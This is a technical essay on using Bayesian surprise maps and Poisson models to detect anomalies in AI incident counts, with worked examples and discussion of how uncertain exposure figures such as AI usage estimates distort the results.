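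Correll and Heer took shortcuts because full Bayesian calculations can be slow or restrict the analyst to a few convenient families of models. They wanted to update a map in real time, mix very different kinds of model, and keep the results simple enough for analysts to interpret. They also assumed that analysts would look at an ordinary map alongside the surprise map. These trade-offs are reasonable for a live map with thousands of grid cells, but speed hardly matters for a table of a few dozen countries or companies that changes once a quarter, so we can use true likelihoods there.

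### Using true Poisson likelihoods

If we switch to Poisson likelihoods, we no longer need a separate funnel model. When we expect a region to have μ incidents, the typical chance variation is √μ, or 1/√μ as a proportion of μ. A Poisson version of the base-rate model therefore already accounts for rates varying more where exposure is small, which was the purpose of the funnel model.

But we do need a rival model that allows regions to differ, as the last row of the table above shows. With 10,000 incidents, the base-rate model predicts 8,000 in country A, and the actual figure of 7,000 is about 11 standard deviations too low. The Poisson calculation still gives the base-rate model a probability of almost 1, because the uniform model fits even worse.

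A simple pair of models is "this region has the common rate" and "this region has its own rate". For the second, we can draw the region's rate from a gamma distribution whose mean is the common rate. With a shape parameter of 4, the standard deviation of the rates is half their mean. The probability of n incidents is then a negative binomial:

P(n | own rate) = [Γ(4+n) / (Γ(4) n!)] × (4/(4+μ))⁴ × (μ/(4+μ))ⁿ

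In the table below, each region starts at even odds between the two models. The table also includes the two-sided p-value from the funnel formula for comparison, with √μ as the standard error.

| Expected incidents | Recorded incidents | Funnel p-value | Belief in own rate | Signed surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.03 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 14 | 0.21 | 44% | +0.01 |
| 100 | 140 | 0.00006 | 99% | +0.94 |
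| 100 | 101 | 0.92 | 16% | +0.36 |

The first region has four times the expected number of incidents and would be the darkest on a map of rates, but it has only two incidents, which is too few to conclude much from. The second and third regions are both 40% above expectation, but only the third has enough incidents to make chance an unlikely explanation.

The p-value in the first row is too low because the normal distribution is a poor approximation for such small counts. The true Poisson probability of 2 or more incidents is 9%. Many countries and products in an AI incident database would have counts this small, so the error would affect much of the map.

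The last row shows a flaw that better likelihoods do not fix. A count of 101 is almost exactly what we expected, but it still scores as surprising because it strengthens our belief in the common rate. The sign is positive because 101 is above 100, and a count of 99 would score −0.36. Two regions with practically identical records would therefore be different colours, and both would rank higher by surprise than the region with 14 incidents where we expected 10. One remedy is to leave a region white unless its count raises our belief that it has its own rate.

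The choice of 4 for the gamma distribution's shape is a judgement about how much regions usually differ. A larger shape would mean we expect them to be more alike. With enough regions, we could estimate the shape from the data.

### The bayesiansurpriser package

Shkolnik released the package in April 2026. By default, it treats the uniform, base-rate and funnel models as equally likely at the start, then scores each region by updating those odds with that region's data alone. It reports surprise in bits, with or without a sign, and can draw the map. It also offers a version of the funnel model that uses a Poisson standard error, though this still produces a p-value.

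The documentation uses sudden infant deaths in North Carolina's 100 counties as an example. Northampton County had 9 deaths among 1,421 births, when about 3 would be expected at the state's average rate. It scores +0.58 bits with the default models. *Introduction to bayesiansurpriser*, one of the package's guides, also replaces the funnel model with a Gaussian one and gives the base-rate model half of the prior probability, which raises the county's score to +1.87 bits.

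Another guide, *Understanding Model Types*, shows the highest county score under three sets of models. The score is 0.60 bits with the default three, almost exactly 1 bit with the uniform and base-rate models, and 0 with the uniform model alone. The zero is correct because belief in a single model starts at 100% and stays there. A uniform model by itself therefore gives a blank map when the divergence is calculated properly, although Correll and Heer wrote that the map would be no better or worse than an ordinary heatmap.

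The score of almost 1 bit suggests that the package may not use the overlap formula its manual gives for both of these models. No county has more than 7% of the state's deaths, so under that formula both models would overlap fairly well with the data, and the surprise would be close to zero. A score near 1 bit requires the data to rule out one of the two models almost completely. *Understanding Model Types* describes the likelihoods differently, as probabilities for each observation, which may explain the discrepancy. Anyone who wants to publish scores from the package should check the code first.

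The package's results for Canada also differ from the published map. *Complete Function Reference with Examples* lists Ontario first with 0.618 bits and Quebec second with 0.602, but Nunavut is fifth of the 13 provinces and territories with 0.586. Nine of the 13 score between 0.585 and 0.589. If the data rule out one of three equally likely models and leave the other two equally likely, the surprise is log₂ 1.5, or 0.585 bits. This probably happened in most of the country, and it leaves very little difference between the scores.

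Part of the difference may come from an error in the original demonstration software. According to Shkolnik, for some maps it multiplied each model's prior by its likelihood but did not rescale the results to add up to 1. The score then becomes

Σ P(M) × P(D | M) × log₂ P(D | M)

which is not a true divergence. Its size is zero if every model fits perfectly, but also if no model fits at all. It peaks when the likelihoods are about 0.37, where it reaches 0.53 bits. For the funnel model, this corresponds to a region only 0.9 standard errors from the mean, and regions further out would score less. This makes the score unreliable even for ranking.

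The colour scales for the synthetic data, the fires and a third map of earthquakes near Fiji all run from −0.53 to +0.53. The 0.53 in the batch-size comparison may therefore be the formula's upper limit rather than a value Correll and Heer measured. The seabird map's scale extends to 0.9, so this formula cannot account for all the maps.

The package rescales the beliefs by default and keeps the old calculation only for comparison. One of its guides, *Bayesian Surprise with US Census Data (tidycensus)*, warns that the scores depend on the chosen models and that population size can strongly affect them. It recommends checking each map against the raw rates and a funnel plot, a chart of rates against population size. For maps of all US counties, it suggests leaving out those with fewer than 50,000 or 100,000 people. This would be hard to do with AI incidents, because most regions are likely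 to have small counts and leaving them out could empty much of the map.

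## A worked example with AI incident counts

The numbers in this example are invented. Three regions use the same kind of chatbot, and one database records incidents from all of them. Past records give a baseline of 2 recorded incidents per million users per year. The latest year looks like this:

| Region | Users | Recorded incidents | Expected at baseline | Incidents per million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
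| A | 100 million | 240 | 200 | 2.4 |
| B | 40 million | 80 | 80 | 2.0 |
| C | 1 million | 5 | 2 | 5.0 |

A map of counts would highlight A, and a map of rates would highlight C. B is exactly at the baseline.

We compare three models. The baseline model has a prior probability of 0.8. A higher model, with 1.2 times the baseline rate, and a lower model, with 0.8 times the baseline rate, each have a prior of 0.1. We score each region separately, starting from these priors. We assume for now that the user figures are right and that incidents are equally likely to reach the database from all three regions.

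### From counts to scores

To compare two Poisson models on the same count, we only need the ratio of their likelihoods, because the factorials cancel. If the baseline expects μ incidents and a rival expects m times as many, the ratio is

P(n | mμ) / P(n | μ) = mⁿ e^(−(m−1)μ)

For region A, n is 240 and μ is 200.

- Higher model: 1.2²⁴⁰ × e^(−40) = 42.8
- Lower model: 0.8²⁴⁰ × e^(40) = 0.0000013

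The count is therefore about 43 times as probable under the higher model as under the baseline. Multiplying by the priors gives weights of 0.8 for the baseline, 4.28 for the higher model and practically nothing for the lower one. The weights add up to 5.08, so the posterior probabilities are 0.157 for the baseline and 0.843 for the higher model. The surprise is then

0.157 × log₂(0.157 / 0.8) + 0.843 × log₂(0.843 / 0.1) = −0.37 + 2.59 = 2.22 bits

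For B the two ratios are 0.243 and 0.157, and for C they are 1.67 and 0.49. The same steps give these results:

| Region | Belief in baseline | Belief in higher model | Belief in lower model | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16% | 84% | under 0.1% | 2.22 |
| B | 95% | 3% | 2% | 0.14 |
| C | 79% | 16% | 5% | 0.05 |

A is only 20% above expectation, but when 200 incidents are expected, the probability of 240 or more is about 0.3%. C is 150% above expectation, but a region with 2 expected incidents will have 5 or more in about one year in nineteen. The three models also have similar expected counts for C (2.4, 2 and 1.6), so five incidents there provide little evidence for one model over another.

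### Confirmation and anomaly

B's count exactly matches the expected count, yet its surprise score is almost three times C's. Observing 80 incidents when we expected 80 is fairly good evidence against both alternatives to the baseline, so it raises belief in the baseline from 80% to 95%. Anyone investigating the regions in order of surprise would look at B before C and find nothing unusual in B.

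The simplest check is whether belief in the baseline rose or fell. It fell a long way for A, rose for B, and fell by about one percentage point for C. We can also split the score into two parts:

surprise = surprise about whether the region departs from baseline + P(not baseline | D) × surprise about which way it departs

To calculate the surprise about whether a rate departs from the baseline, we merge the higher and lower models into a single "not baseline" model and compare the two options that remain. To calculate the surprise about direction, we look only at how belief is divided between the higher and lower models. Of A's 2.22 bits, 1.38 are about whether it departs from the baseline and 0.84 are about direction. Almost all of B's 0.14 bits are about whether it departs, and it probably doesn't. C's score is almost entirely about direction. The data barely change the chance that C is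 unusual, but if it is, its rate is more likely to be high than low.

A sensible map would colour only the regions where belief in the baseline fell, with the shade set by the first part of the score. Region A would then be dark, B white and C too pale to notice.

Shannon surprise does not solve the problem. Its values are 8.4 bits for A, 4.7 for B and 4.8 for C. B and C are practically equal because any exact count near 80 is improbable, even the most likely one. The probability of a count at least as high as the one recorded would be better to report alongside the Bayesian score.

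The baseline's high prior of 0.8 also limits the score a region can get by confirming the baseline to log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits. Any higher score must come from a region where belief in the baseline fell. A score below 0.32 bits could come from a rise or a fall in that belief.

### Changing the models

The example is a favourable one because 240 is exactly 1.2 times 200, so the higher model fits A perfectly. Suppose we had instead chosen rival models at 2 and 0.5 times the baseline, with the same priors. The models would then predict 400, 200 and 100 incidents in A, and 240 is far closer to 200 than to 400 or 100. Belief in the baseline rises to almost 100%, and A scores 0.32 bits, all of it from confirming the baseline. C's five incidents are 4.3 times as probable under the doubled rate as under the baseline, so belief in the baseline falls to 64% and C scores 0.40 bits.

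With the same counts, C is now the anomaly and A is an ordinary region. C could not stand out until we added a model with double the rate.

The table below adds two more sets of models. One combines all four rivals, with a prior of 0.05 each. The other uses the "own rate" model from the Poisson version of the surprise map, with a prior of 0.2. The percentages show the posterior belief in the baseline, which started at 80% in every case.

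| Rivals to the baseline | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.8 times | 2.22 bits (16%) | 0.14 bits (95%) | 0.05 bits (79%) |
| 2 and 0.5 times | 0.32 bits (100%) | 0.32 bits (100%) | 0.40 bits (64%) |
| All four | 2.39 bits (27%) | 0.23 bits (98%) | 0.25 bits (71%) |
| Own rate | 0.44 bits (44%) | 0.13 bits (95%) | 0.007 bits (76%) |

The coarse pair in the second row gives A and B the same score, although A is 20% above expectation and B is exactly on it. A stops counting as an anomaly once the higher model exceeds about 1.4 times the baseline. The last two rows avoid this problem because they include both small and large departures. The own-rate model gives A a lower score because it spreads its probability over a wide range of rates and puts only a little near 2.4 per million.

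The choice of models should depend on how large a departure would matter. If a regulator would act on a 20% excess, the model space needs a model near 1.2. The analyst should also fix the models before looking at the counts, because choosing them afterwards would let the analyst decide which region to highlight. Correll and Heer note that two surprise maps are directly comparable only if they share the same model space.

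### Changing the priors

The next table returns to the original three models and changes only the priors.

| Prior on baseline, higher and lower | A | B | C | Belief in baseline for A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 1.43 bits | 0.45 bits | 0.16 bits | 2% |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.22 bits | 0.14 bits | 0.05 bits | 16% |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.15 bits | 0.01 bits | 0.005 bits | 70% |

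Changing the priors leaves the order of the regions the same but changes the scores a lot. A's score is highest with the middle set of priors. An observer with even priors already gave the higher model a fair chance, so the data change their beliefs less. An observer who was 98% sure of the baseline is still 70% sure of it after seeing the data, even though the score is over 1 bit. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the baseline is probably wrong, and anyone who publishes one should include the posterior probabilities.

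### Allowing for a difference in reporting

The baseline of 2 recorded incidents per million users combines harm and reporting. It could represent 20 harmful events per million users, of which one in ten reaches the database. Suppose that incidents in A are 1.2 times as likely to be reported as elsewhere, perhaps because more journalists there cover AI. The reporting probability in A is then 0.12, and the expected count is

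μ = 100 × 20 × 0.12 = 240

A's count now equals the expected count. The likelihood ratios fall to 0.014 for the higher model and 0.004 for the lower one, belief in the baseline rises to 99.8%, and the surprise is 0.30 bits, all of which reflects stronger belief in the baseline. A was the most anomalous region on the map and now supports the baseline most strongly, though its count has not changed. An exposure figure that was too low by the same factor would have the same effect, and we cannot tell from the counts alone whether extra harm or extra reporting produced the excess.

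For his CensusMapper child poverty map (2017), Jens von Bergmann accounted for incomplete data by adjusting the standard deviation by each area's survey return rate, so that areas with few returns counted for less. That makes sense if we know only that the data are unreliable. If we know the direction and size of the reporting gap, as in the example, we should correct the expected count instead.

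### Products, harm types and months

The arithmetic is the same for any category with a count and an expected count. For products, exposure might be measured in conversations or miles, and the baseline must use the same unit. If two products have no common unit, as with a chatbot and a car, we can still compare each one with its own past. The score then shows which product has departed from its record, but it doesn't tell us which is more dangerous.

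Exposure may be the same for every harm type, as when the same chatbot users could suffer fraud, bad medical advice or a privacy breach. Each type then needs its own baseline. If a language model assigns the harm types, as in MIT's incident tracker, a change to the classifier could look like a change in the harms.

Monthly counts need a baseline that accounts for the season. In Correll and Heer's seabird data, 83% of small alcid deaths normally fall in December or January, so a December peak alone is not an anomaly. Reports of students cheating with AI probably also peak around school exams.

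If we score the counts monthly, we also have to decide whether to carry beliefs forward. If A's users stay constant and its 240 incidents arrive at 20 a month, we expect 16.7 each month at the baseline. When we start each month from the original priors, the surprise is about 0.05 bits and belief in the baseline rises to 83%, because 20 incidents in a single month is unremarkable. When we carry beliefs forward, the higher model becomes more probable than the baseline in the seventh month, and belief in the baseline ends the year at 16%. We could therefore miss a steady 20% excess for years if we restart a monthly chart from the original priors each time.

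### What the analyst must supply

The incident database supplies only the counts. The analyst must add five things:

- A baseline, the number of harmful events per unit of exposure that we would consider normal.
- The exposure of each region, product or period, in the same unit as the baseline.
- The reporting probability for each one. If the baseline is already a rate of recorded incidents, as here, only the differences in reporting matter.
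- The models, including how large a departure each one represents.
- The prior probability of each model.

The counts also need a clear definition. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, recommend a question of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where the letters stand for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. They asked how many US conversations about suicide or self-harm involved a chatbot encouraging it or failing to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. When they estimated the number of cases within each entry, the 2025 figure rose to between 10,014 and 110,025, because some entries described many people at once. Three of the 12 entries were safety tests. Using 12 or 10,014 in the Poisson formula would give very different scores,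 and the larger figure would break the formula's assumption that events are independent.

The baseline should come from outside the counts we are scoring. In the example, the three regions together have 325 incidents and 141 million users, or 2.3 incidents per million users. If we used that average as the baseline, we would expect 230 incidents in A, and its score would fall to 0.26 bits, all from confirmation. A has 71% of the users, so its own excess raises the average we judge it against. According to the R package manual, *Bayesian Surprise for De-Biasing Thematic Maps* (Shkolnik, 2026), the funnel model estimates its target rate from the data unless the user enters one. Entering one would be better for AI incidents, because a few countries or companies may dominate the total.

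*Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) estimates the share of each country's population that uses AI, from 5% in Afghanistan and 6% in Bangladesh to 34.5% in Australia. Because these shares differ so much, dividing incidents by total population would be a poor substitute for dividing by users. Reporting probabilities are much harder to find than these exposure figures. Mengesha and colleagues grade their estimates of harm and exposure by whether they come from direct measurement, a combination of partial sources or expert judgement, and their confidence in the result is the lower of the two grades. If an expert's plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, they give no estimate. The same rule would suit a surprise map, which would leave regions grey where an input is missing.

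The analyst chooses the models and priors by judgement, and software can only make them easier to adjust. *SurpriseExplora* (2025) presents an interactive tool for adjusting them, on the grounds that the tuning makes such maps difficult or impossible for people without technical skills.

### Published applications

Searches of the web and preprint servers in late 2026 found no published study that applies Bayesian surprise to public AI incident counts. The closest work uses other methods to address the same problem, that incident counts mix harm, exposure and reporting. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues use a hidden Markov model, which assumes that risk moves between unobserved states. They estimate the probability of each of six states in every month and could calculate Bayesian surprise from how new data change those probabilities, but do not. For deepfakes, they use an algorithm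 that identifies the dates when the trend changed. It assigns no probabilities to the alternatives, so there are no beliefs to compare before and after new data.

Mengesha and colleagues compare two periods and ask whether exposure and harm per unit of exposure have grown. They call the problem "escalating" if both have grown and "mitigating" if exposure has grown but harm per unit has fallen. Unlike a comparison between regions, this one largely cancels out a stable reporting bias. If incidents in A were always 1.2 times as likely to be reported, comparing A with its previous year would remove the bias without the need to measure it.

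## Measuring exposure and the effect of getting it wrong

An expected count is only as good as the exposure figure behind it, and for most AI systems we first have to decide what counts as exposure. Miles driven are a natural unit for self-driving cars, but medicine has no such obvious unit. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, describes three candidates:

- Model outputs include every prediction, risk score or flag, whether or not a clinician sees it. One hospital stay can produce hundreds.
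- Assisted decisions are the documented cases in which an AI system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. Hospitals could count them if electronic health records marked them, but most records don't.
- Patient encounters include every visit or stay in which an AI system is active at all. They are the easiest to estimate, but a trivial use counts as much as a decisive one.

The choice can change which hospital looks more dangerous. Suppose two hospitals each record 12 harmful events in a year (the figures are invented).

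| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 2,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Assisted decisions | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Patient encounters | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmful events per million outputs | 6 | 24 |
| Harmful events per 10,000 decisions | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Harmful events per 10,000 encounters | 6 | 6 |

Hospital 1 looks four times as safe per output, 25% more dangerous per decision and no different per encounter. Dividing by outputs makes a hospital look safer if it produces alerts that nobody reads, so assisted decisions seem the better denominator where harm reaches the patient through a clinician. Santoro points out that even this rate would not show that AI caused the harm. Showing that would require a comparison with unassisted care. Santoro also wants the denominator broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because an average can hide a much higher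 failure rate in one group of patients.

Other fields lack even a list of the things to count when measuring exposure. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes. For deepfakes, we might count the fake files, the people who see them or the situations in which one could do damage, but no register of any of these exists.

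### Usage data for countries and products

Microsoft publishes some of the broadest figures for comparing AI use across countries. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. The estimates for the second quarter of 2026, published on 21 September, cover 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

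The worldwide share was 18.8%, up from 17.8% a quarter earlier. The United Arab Emirates had 73.3%, Singapore 64.3% and Thailand 13.4%, according to a summary by the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). The United States had 33.0%, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). That report gives the Emirates 70.1%, which is the first-quarter figure in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Anyone taking exposure data from news coverage should check which quarter each figure is from.

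Microsoft estimates AI use by scaling up anonymised activity on its own platforms to each country's population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the measure covers selected AI websites and apps but not AI features inside other software, such as office programs, and that its coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China is limited. Where Microsoft has too little data, it gives a country the average for its region. Several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa therefore have identical values in the related chart *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). On a surprise map, an anomaly in one of these countries might only mean that it uses AI more or less than its neighbours. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* concedes that no single metric is perfect but calls this the strongest cross-country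 measure available.

*How people are using GenAI chatbots* (Mollins, Descubes and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative to the OECD's measure of AI use. It takes the web analytics company Similarweb's estimates of unique visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites and divides them by total population. Across the countries studied, average use rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% a year later. The measure leaves out embedded AI and software that calls a model directly, and it is less reliable for small countries.

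The two measures give substantially different user counts for Singapore. Mollins and colleagues put usage at 63% of the whole population by the end of 2025, while Microsoft's later figure is 64.3% of working-age people only. If about three quarters of Singapore's population is of working age, Microsoft's figure equals 48% of the whole population, so the OECD count of users is about 30% higher. Children and pensioners who use chatbots probably account for some of the gap.

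For a single product, the developer's own data should be better. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index of how people use its Claude models. Anthropic (2026) sampled transcripts from November 2025, both from the Claude.ai website and from businesses that connect their software to Claude. A later edition, *Learning curves*, covers data from February 2026. The index also compares each country's share of Claude.ai use with its share of the working-age population, a comparison Anthropic introduced in 2025 for more than 150 countries.

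India accounts for 5.8% of Claude.ai use, second only to the United States, according to Anthropic's country brief. But it has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people, so if a map of Claude incidents used population as exposure, its expected count for India would be about three times too high. The index covers only Claude and gives each country's share of use rather than its number of conversations, so it is enough for comparing countries but not for calculating an absolute rate.

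For OpenAI, Mengesha and colleagues collected figures for ChatGPT's weekly users: 140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. These figures don't measure how much each person uses ChatGPT, so someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who talks to it for hours every night. The evidence for the split by country is even weaker. For the American share, about 18%, they had to rely on a website that compiles statistics.

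Even perfect data on AI users would measure exposure for only some kinds of incident. The victim of a deepfake scam need not use AI, and the scammer may live in another country. The right exposure for a national map of such scams is the number of people scammers target, which none of these datasets measures.

### Harmful chatbot responses about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate exposure themselves for their question about US conversations on suicide and self-harm. They found no direct measurement of either the conversations or the harmful responses, so they combined partial sources to estimate both. These estimates therefore fall in the second of the framework's four evidence tiers, with medium confidence.

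The calculation goes as follows:

1. Take ChatGPT's weekly users and fill in the missing months with straight lines.
2. Scale up to all chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, which fell from about 75% to 60%.
3. Take 18% of the total as American. This gives 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
4. Multiply by 0.15%, the share of weekly users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI in October 2025.
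5. Multiply by the share of responses that OpenAI would class as undesired. They estimate this at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October after an update.

The first four steps give about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The fifth gives 2.4 million harmful responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harmful responses therefore rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, and the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to about 33%. (Mengesha and colleagues print this division upside down, as 3/1.7, but their answer of about 0.55 is right.)

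The estimated level is doubtful. OpenAI measured undesired responses in challenging conversations, so the failure rate in ordinary ones may be much lower. It published no such measurements for models before GPT-4o, so the values for the start of 2024 are assumed. The calculation also applies OpenAI's percentages to every other chatbot, including companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and designed to agree with their users.

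The trend is more reliable than the level, and errors in exposure hardly affect it. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the undesired share, so exposure cancels when they divide harm by exposure. If the true number of conversations in 2025 were 24 million instead of 12 million, the estimate of harmful responses would double and the rate would stay at 33%. The fall in the rate depends almost entirely on OpenAI's account of how its models improved. The fall is a weak test of whether dividing by exposure works, because the rate was an input to the calculation.

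Mengesha and colleagues express the uncertainty in each estimate as a factor u. The true value has a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by u and the estimate times u. They set u to 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, then simulated many possible values. Of the simulated results, 58.6% were "Mitigating" (more exposure but less harm per use), 9.8% were "Escalating" and 31.6% could not be classified.

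These weights are hard to reproduce. If we treat any change under 5% as flat, as they describe, the same factors give about 82% for Mitigating, 14% for Escalating and 4% for unclassifiable. The odds of Mitigating over Escalating are six to one in both versions, so their software presumably applies a stricter test before it classifies a result. They also drew harm and exposure independently, although harm is a multiple of exposure. If the factor of 2 for harm already includes the 1.5 for exposure, letting the shared error cancel would raise the 82% to about 91%.

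Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12, whereas a tripling of exposure alone would have raised them only to 6. Adjusting the counts only for exposure would therefore suggest that chatbots had become twice as dangerous per conversation, although the estimates suggest that they became nearly twice as safe. If the estimates are right, the number of entries per million harmful responses rose from 0.8 to 3, but counts this small could easily be misleading.

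Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on three more questions. They could not classify two kinds of intentional harm, cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers do not announce their attempts and nobody reports the ones that fail. They could classify fraud with cloned voices only by using a broad population as the exposure instead of the people the fraudsters targeted.

### GitHub stars as a measure of deepfake tools

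Abraham and colleagues needed an exposure figure for deepfakes and settled on GitHub stars. GitHub is a website where programmers share code, and a star works much like a bookmark. They added up the stars of eight popular tools, six for swapping faces and two for cloning voices, and halved the weight of each star every 24 months because tools go out of date. They then fitted this model to 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025:

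log μ = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × media + log E

Here t is time, "media" is the level of Google searches for "deepfake", and E is the star index. E has no coefficient, so in the model, doubling the stars doubles the expected number of incidents. Finally, they looked for dates when the gap between the actual and expected counts shifted.

The main break came in March 2022, with the gap low for the 60 months before it and higher for the 43 months after. The raw counts did not surge until 2023, so the adjusted series appears to show the change a year earlier. Abraham and colleagues link the break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. But they say Roop set off the 2023 surge, so it is unlikely to have caused a break in March 2022.

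They tested the result in several ways:

- They changed the half-life of a star to 6 and 12 months. The main break moved to February 2022.
- They reran the analysis with the original 24 months. The main break moved to September 2021, six months before the date in the main analysis, with no explanation of the difference.
- They tried four values for the extra spread in the counts and still found a low period followed by a high one.
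- They varied how readily the algorithm adds breaks. Half of the settings gave the same three segments as the main analysis, and the rest gave between two and eight.

A lasting rise around the start of 2022 therefore seems fairly secure, but its date does not. None of these checks tests the most important assumption, that stars track the use of deepfake tools, because every version relies on the same stars from the same eight projects. Someone may star a tool and never run it, and a scammer who pays for a commercial service leaves no star.

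The 2025 figures show how much the result depends on the exposure measure. From February to September the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the whole period, but the adjusted signal was close to its historical average. Abraham and colleagues attribute this to the growth in stars, and leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or stars had simply grown faster than incidents.

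The signal compares the actual count with the model's expected count, which depends on the time trend as well as the stars. If t is in years, as the size of the coefficients implies, the trend alone multiplies the expected incidents per star more than fivefold between the middle and the end of the period. A reading near average in 2025 therefore means that incidents kept up with an accelerating trend, not that the rate per star had returned to its earlier level.

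### An index of incidents and usage

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a proposal for insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) wanted a measure for generative AI equivalent to road deaths per mile. They built one index of incidents and one of usage, each an average of series scaled to equal 1 in 2023.

The incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on banned accounts and harmful content. The usage index combines Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, ChatGPT's daily messages, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on connecting software to models. Business spending counts twice to balance the consumer data.

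By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 and the usage index to 19.3, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80%. Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation after removing each series and each pair of series in turn, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. In the other version, only the company disclosures remained in the incident index, and these had almost no data for 2023.

The direction is robust, but the size depends on which series are included. Removing a single series can put the usage index anywhere from 15 to 34. Each measure also has its own bias. User numbers don't capture how heavily people use a product. Models that reason at length before answering inflate the volume of text, and so does Google's addition of AI to every search. Business spending doesn't account for the falling price of the same amount of AI.

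The choice of denominator can determine whether a rate appears to rise or fall. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 and daily messages by a factor of 5.8, so the rate per message fell by about 12%. ChatGPT's average weekly users grew by a factor of only about 2.6, based on linear interpolation between figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected, so the rate per user roughly doubled. Both could be true because people were sending more messages each. But moderation figures also rise when a company gets better at detecting violations.

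Trout and colleagues conclude that usage is growing much faster than incidents, and the evidence supports this. They are rightly more tentative about whether AI is becoming more reliable, because they have only three annual data points and suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of failures as AI becomes routine. That would make the ratio of incidents to usage fall even if the systems were no safer.

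### How an exposure error becomes a false alarm

Suppose that a region is perfectly normal but its true exposure is larger than the recorded figure by a fraction ε (epsilon). If we expect μ incidents, the region will actually average μ(1 + ε). The average excess is therefore εμ. Chance variation in a Poisson count is about √μ, so the region will appear to be

εμ / √μ = ε√μ

standard deviations above expectation. With a 20% error and 200 expected incidents, this is 0.2 × √200, or 2.8 standard deviations. An analyst would normally treat that as a real anomaly.

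The table below gives the chance that a normal region will exceed its expected count by at least two standard deviations.

| Expected incidents | Average shift from a 20% error (standard deviations) | Chance of a false alarm, correct exposure | Chance of a false alarm, 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 5% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.9 | 3% | 18% |
| 200 | 2.8 | 2% | 77% |
| 2,000 | 8.9 | 2% | almost 100% |

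Most false alarms on a map of rates occur in small regions, where chance dominates. Surprise maps correct for this by giving more weight to large counts, but this makes them most vulnerable to exposure errors where counts are largest. The same percentage error in exposure would be more likely to produce a false anomaly for the United States or ChatGPT than for Malta or a little-used app.

As a rough guide, the error matters as much as chance once μ reaches 1/ε², which is 25 incidents for a 20% error and 4 for a 50% error. A gap of 30%, like the one between the two estimates for Singapore, would start to outweigh chance at about 11 incidents.

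More incident data make the problem worse, because a consistent error in exposure doesn't average out over time as chance variation does. If a region expects 20 incidents a year and we carry our beliefs forward for ten years, the total expected count is 200 and the same 20% error grows from 0.9 standard deviations to 2.8. The error can also hide a real problem, since a region with 25% more harm per use will look normal if its recorded exposure is 20% too high.

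Errors in measuring exposure distort comparisons between regions only to the extent that the errors differ between them. If Microsoft's measure misses 30% of AI use in every country, and we use the same measure to calculate the baseline rate, the two errors cancel. Similarly, an error that stays the same from year to year cancels when we compare a country with its own past. The errors don't cancel if AI inside office software is common in one country and rare in another, or is spreading quickly.

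### Adding uncertainty to the expected count

The remedy is to admit that we do not know the expected count exactly. Let τ (tau) be the typical fractional error in exposure, so that τ = 0.2 means errors of around 20% in either direction. The recorded count then varies for two reasons. Chance contributes a variance of μ, as before. The uncertain exposure contributes (τμ)², because its standard deviation is τμ. If the two are independent, we can add them:

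variance = μ + τ²μ²

Region A in the worked example had 240 incidents when we expected 200. Chance contributes 200 to the variance, and uncertainty about exposure contributes 0.04 × 40,000 = 1,600. The total variance is 1,800, so the standard deviation is about 42. The excess of 40 incidents is therefore about 0.9 standard deviations, compared with 2.8 when we accounted only for chance.

To calculate Bayesian surprise, we need a full probability for each count as well as a variance. If we describe the uncertainty in exposure with a gamma distribution, each model's Poisson likelihood becomes a negative binomial with the same mean and a shape parameter of 1/τ², which is 25 here. Using the negative binomial for all three models in the worked example, with the original priors, reduces A's surprise from 2.22 bits to 0.09 and raises the final belief in the baseline from 16% to 83%.

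This stops most of the false alarms but makes real anomalies much harder to find. The next table gives the excess a region needs to reach two standard deviations.

| Expected incidents | Excess needed if exposure is exact | Excess needed if τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141% | 147% |
| 20 | 45% | 60% |
| 200 | 14% | 42% |
| 2,000 | 4% | 40% |

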